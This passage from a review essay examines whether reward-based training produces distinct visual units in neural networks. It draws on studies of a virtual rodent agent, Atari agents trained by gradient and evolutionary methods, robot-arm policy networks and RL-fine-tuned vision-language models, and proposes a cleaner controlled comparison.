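Some weaknesses of the comparison come from the agent, which Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) described in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*. They found the bowl task hard to learn alongside the others, so they added a weak training term that pulled the agent towards the behaviour of an expert trained on that task. The agent was therefore trained almost, but not entirely, by reward. They report that this term made different seeds solve all four tasks more reliably, which implies that results varied more between seeds without it. That makes it harder to rely on a single run, although the three copies of each of the other networks gave very similar results.

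The networks' training also differed in ways unrelated to the teaching signal. Lindsay and colleagues trained the seven other networks with a penalty on large weights, for 75 passes through a fixed collection of images. The agent was trained by a different procedure and generated its own images as it learned. A penalty on weights can itself reduce the number of directions in which activity varies, so part of the gap in the table may not be due to reward.

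### Comparisons with the brain

Lindsay and colleagues also compared the networks with recordings from five visual areas of the mouse brain. On average, the second recorded layer of the reward-trained network was the best match for all five areas, but some individual copies of the network that had learned to recognise consecutive images matched better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Predict Visual Responses in the Brain*, Piriyajitakonkij, Itthipuripat and colleagues (2021) trained networks by reward to play a 3D computer game. These networks predicted responses in early visual areas about as well as a network trained on labels, but did worse in higher areas. Object detectors would be expected in higher areas, so the weaker predictions there don't support the idea that reward is especially good at producing them.

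### Reward without gradients

Evolutionary algorithms use the same reward as gradient-based ones but don't calculate how each weight contributed to an error. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Petroski Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018), the work behind Uber's article on units in Seaquest agents, compares the two approaches. It covers 55 Atari games and seven algorithms, of which five use gradients, including DQN, and two are evolutionary. Each algorithm the team trained itself was run from at least three random starts. All seven use the same three convolutional layers.

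One of the evolutionary algorithms, Deep GA, keeps a population of 1,000 networks. It repeatedly selects the 20 that score highest and makes new networks by adding small random changes to their weights. A network's final weights are therefore

w(T) = w(0) + m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T

where each m is a random change that survived selection. Unlike in gradient training, no image enters this sum. The images affect the weights only by affecting the score, so nothing in the rule makes the weights look like a picture.

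The first-layer filters fit this difference. Gradient training produced some filters that resembled edge detectors, though never as crisply as in image classifiers, perhaps because Atari screens are visually simple. Evolutionary algorithms produced less regular filters, even when they scored about as well. In the game Venture, where DQN and another gradient method often failed to learn, their filters also looked more random. Gradient training therefore didn't produce regular filters unless the network also learned something about the game.

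Gradient training also produced filters with larger weights on the current frame than on the three earlier frames in each input. The evolutionary algorithms did not. One of the evolutionary algorithms penalised large weights, so the lack of a penalty can't explain the difference.

Irregular weights don't prove that the evolved units detect different things. Harmless random changes can survive alongside useful ones, and may make the useful ones hard to see in the weights. Petroski Such and colleagues therefore also watched the activations during play. In an agent trained with Ape-X, a variant of DQN, they noticed a channel in the third convolutional layer that followed the player's submarine, and confirmed that the submarine appeared in the image patches that excited it most. They found no similarly specialised unit in the evolved networks, where activity seemed to be spread over more units.

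This is the closest anyone has come to showing that gradients, and not just reward, produce object detectors, but the evidence is weak. Petroski Such and colleagues found the channel by eye and report no selectivity index or ablation for it. The agents also behaved differently. In all three runs, the evolved agents dived to the bottom of the sea and shot fish until their oxygen ran out, while Ape-X learned to surface. An agent that stays at the bottom has less use for a unit that tracks the submarine's height. A2C, a gradient method, settled on the same poor strategy as the evolved agents. Looking for a submarine channel in its networks would help separate the effect of gradients from that of behaviour, but no such search is reported.

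Even two gradient methods can produce units that look different. Petroski Such and colleagues synthesised a preferred image for an output of Rainbow, another successor to DQN, and it seemed to contain the submarine and the seabed. The equivalent images for DQN were not interpretable. Both methods learn from the same rewards, but DQN predicts the average future reward, while Rainbow predicts how likely each amount is. The example comes from one representative run of each.

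### Organised by reward before any reward

In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) examined how hidden activations change during training. Agents controlled a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object from a tray. Some had convolutional layers and learned from full camera images. Others had only dense layers and received a short code for each image from an autoencoder, a network already trained without reward to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images of the scene.

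Each agent was trained three times, for about a million steps. After 10,000 attempts with the object always in the same place, the agents that used codes succeeded almost every time, while those that used full images succeeded about 20% of the time. With the object in random places, the agents that used codes succeeded in nearly 40% of attempts by the end of training, and those that used full images almost never succeeded.

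McInroe and colleagues reduced the 64 activations of the last shared layer to three dimensions and coloured each image's point by the reward received. In both kinds of trained agent, images with similar rewards lay close together. In the agent with full images, this grouping appeared between attempts 5,000 and 10,000, about when the agent began to succeed.

In the agents that used codes, the activations already placed images with similar rewards together before training, when all the agent's weights were random. This happened with four different ways of choosing those weights, but not in an untrained network that received full images. The autoencoder's codes were therefore enough to produce this order, even though the autoencoder had never received a reward.

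This is probably because the reward in this task, apart from a bonus for success, depended on the distance between the gripper and the object, which is visible in the camera image. A code that preserves the positions of objects will also preserve most of what determines the reward. A layer organised by reward is therefore evidence of reward training only if the reward doesn't simply follow something visible in the image.

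With full images and a randomly placed object, the activations collapsed to a single point for every image within the first 5,000 attempts, and the agent never recovered. The plot would look the same if all the units in a layer had died, but McInroe and colleagues did not report checking for dead units. They conclude that an agent needs a well-organised hidden layer to learn good actions. Their plots show that the two occur together, but showing that learning depends on the organisation would require an experiment that disrupts it. The agents also differed in their layers and in how much training their visual processing had received, so the advantage of the codes can't be attributed to reconstruction alone.

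### Reward as a finishing step

Since 2025, much of the research on reward and vision has concerned vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of activations, which a language model takes as input along with the question. None of these networks learned from reward alone, because their encoders had trained on huge collections of images, often with captions, before reward training began. The experiments therefore test whether reward changes existing visual units, not whether it can create them.

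Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, found that reward can produce different hidden units from training on correct answers. They fine-tuned models by each method, then detached the encoder and trained probes on its activations. In one comparison they used GRPO, a method in which the model gives several answers to each question and training favours those that scored above the group's average. After 1,500 steps of GRPO, the probes classified ImageNet photographs with 53.9% accuracy, compared with 52.0% after training on correct answers. They also did better, by 1.8 percentage points, at identifying which object each part of an image belonged to.

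Most of Song and colleagues' experiments used another method, DPO, which they class as reinforcement learning although it involves no reward during training. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. It had a similar advantage over training on correct answers, but DPO also used more information, because the other method never saw the rejected answers. The researchers acknowledge that giving both methods the same information would strengthen the comparison.

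Later studies found most of the change outside the vision encoder. In *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a vision-language model on four tasks, including Sokoban and finding objects in simulated rooms. At 11 points during training, they trained probes to answer simple questions about the image, such as how many boxes it showed. In Sokoban, the model's success rate rose from 13% to 80%. Probe accuracy stayed between 21% and 24% on the encoder's activations but rose from 48% to 64% in a middle layer of the language model.

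The language model also gave slightly more weight to the image and less to the text. To test whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues increased the weight on the image in the later layers of the original model. Without further training, this raised accuracy on the questions from 25.0% to 27.9% in Sokoban and from 28.9% to 33.9% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. Increasing the weight on the text lowered accuracy in both games. The shift in attention therefore accounts for some of the improvement.

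The two studies' results for the encoder are compatible, although they seem to disagree. Zhang and colleagues compared the encoder with its own earlier state, whereas the GRPO figures from Song and colleagues compare two fine-tuned encoders with each other. The reward-trained encoder would do better in the second comparison even if reward had left it unchanged and training on correct answers had damaged the other. Zhang and colleagues also trained for 150 steps, a tenth as many as Song and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues point out that stable probe accuracy doesn't rule out changes in the activations. Units could swap roles without changing the probe's accuracy.

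Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, support the view that reward mainly changes later processing. Across three model families, reinforcement learning did not consistently improve visual ability. Freezing the middle or late layers of the language model during this training removed most of the gains, while freezing the early layers had a much weaker effect.

A likely reason is that reward for a correct final answer is a poor signal of whether the model read the image correctly. If a model solves only one in five of the Sudoku grids it reads correctly, four in five correct readings get no reward. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, found that on Sudoku and a graph-colouring puzzle, the reward's correlation was 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only 0.34 to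 0.43 with a correct reading of the image. Adding a reward for reading the image correctly raised overall accuracy by up to 6 percentage points.

The same argument applies to an agent trained from scratch, except that its encoder starts with fewer useful features. With a pretrained encoder, training can increase reward by improving how later layers use the existing features. With a randomly initialised encoder, reducing the error may require improving the visual units themselves. Small changes in a pretrained encoder are therefore weak evidence about how reward affects an untrained one.

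### Images, architecture and amount of training

An agent's actions determine which images it receives, so networks trained by different methods rarely receive the same ones. Petroski Such and colleagues trained a classifier to identify, from a single Atari frame, which algorithm had been playing. Its average score in each of 13 games was between 0.73 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The networks therefore received visibly different screens, which may explain some of the differences between their units. Lindsay and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving networks trained in other ways images from the agent's exploration. But the agent's actions had determined those images, and it received them in an order that changed as it improved.

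Architecture can have as large an effect as the training signal. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained agents whose only goal was to survive in a 3D world. Different network designs learned distinct representations and behaved differently despite sharing that goal. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, one encoder's ImageNet accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher when it had trained with a 7-billion-parameter language model instead of a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Switching from training on correct answers to DPO raised accuracy by 1.8 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. The size of the language model, which passes errors back to the encoder, thus affected accuracy more than the kind of training did.

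Training time is easier to equalise, but researchers have to choose whether to match networks on images seen, hours of computing or score reached, because two networks usually don't match on all three. Petroski Such and colleagues saved networks at fixed times, at fixed numbers of frames and on reaching human-level scores, so that others could choose the basis for comparison. Their comparison of filters used the final networks, which had reached different levels of skill.

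Reinforcement learning can also train a network without a task's reward. *Visual Pre-Training on Unlabeled Images using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the method to ordinary images, using self-supervised losses in place of that reward. This produced better representations than the same losses did alone, so the benefit came from the reinforcement learning method, without any goal for an agent to pursue.

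A cleaner test would train every network on one fixed set of recordings. Sokar and colleagues have already trained Atari agents by reward on recorded play, and the same could be done with the rodent, whose images, actions and rewards are public. One network could learn from the rewards and another from labels, with the same images in the same order, the same layers and the same penalty on weights. Training each with several random seeds would show whether the sparse, varied activity in Lindsay and colleagues' single agent comes from reward or from chance in that one training run.
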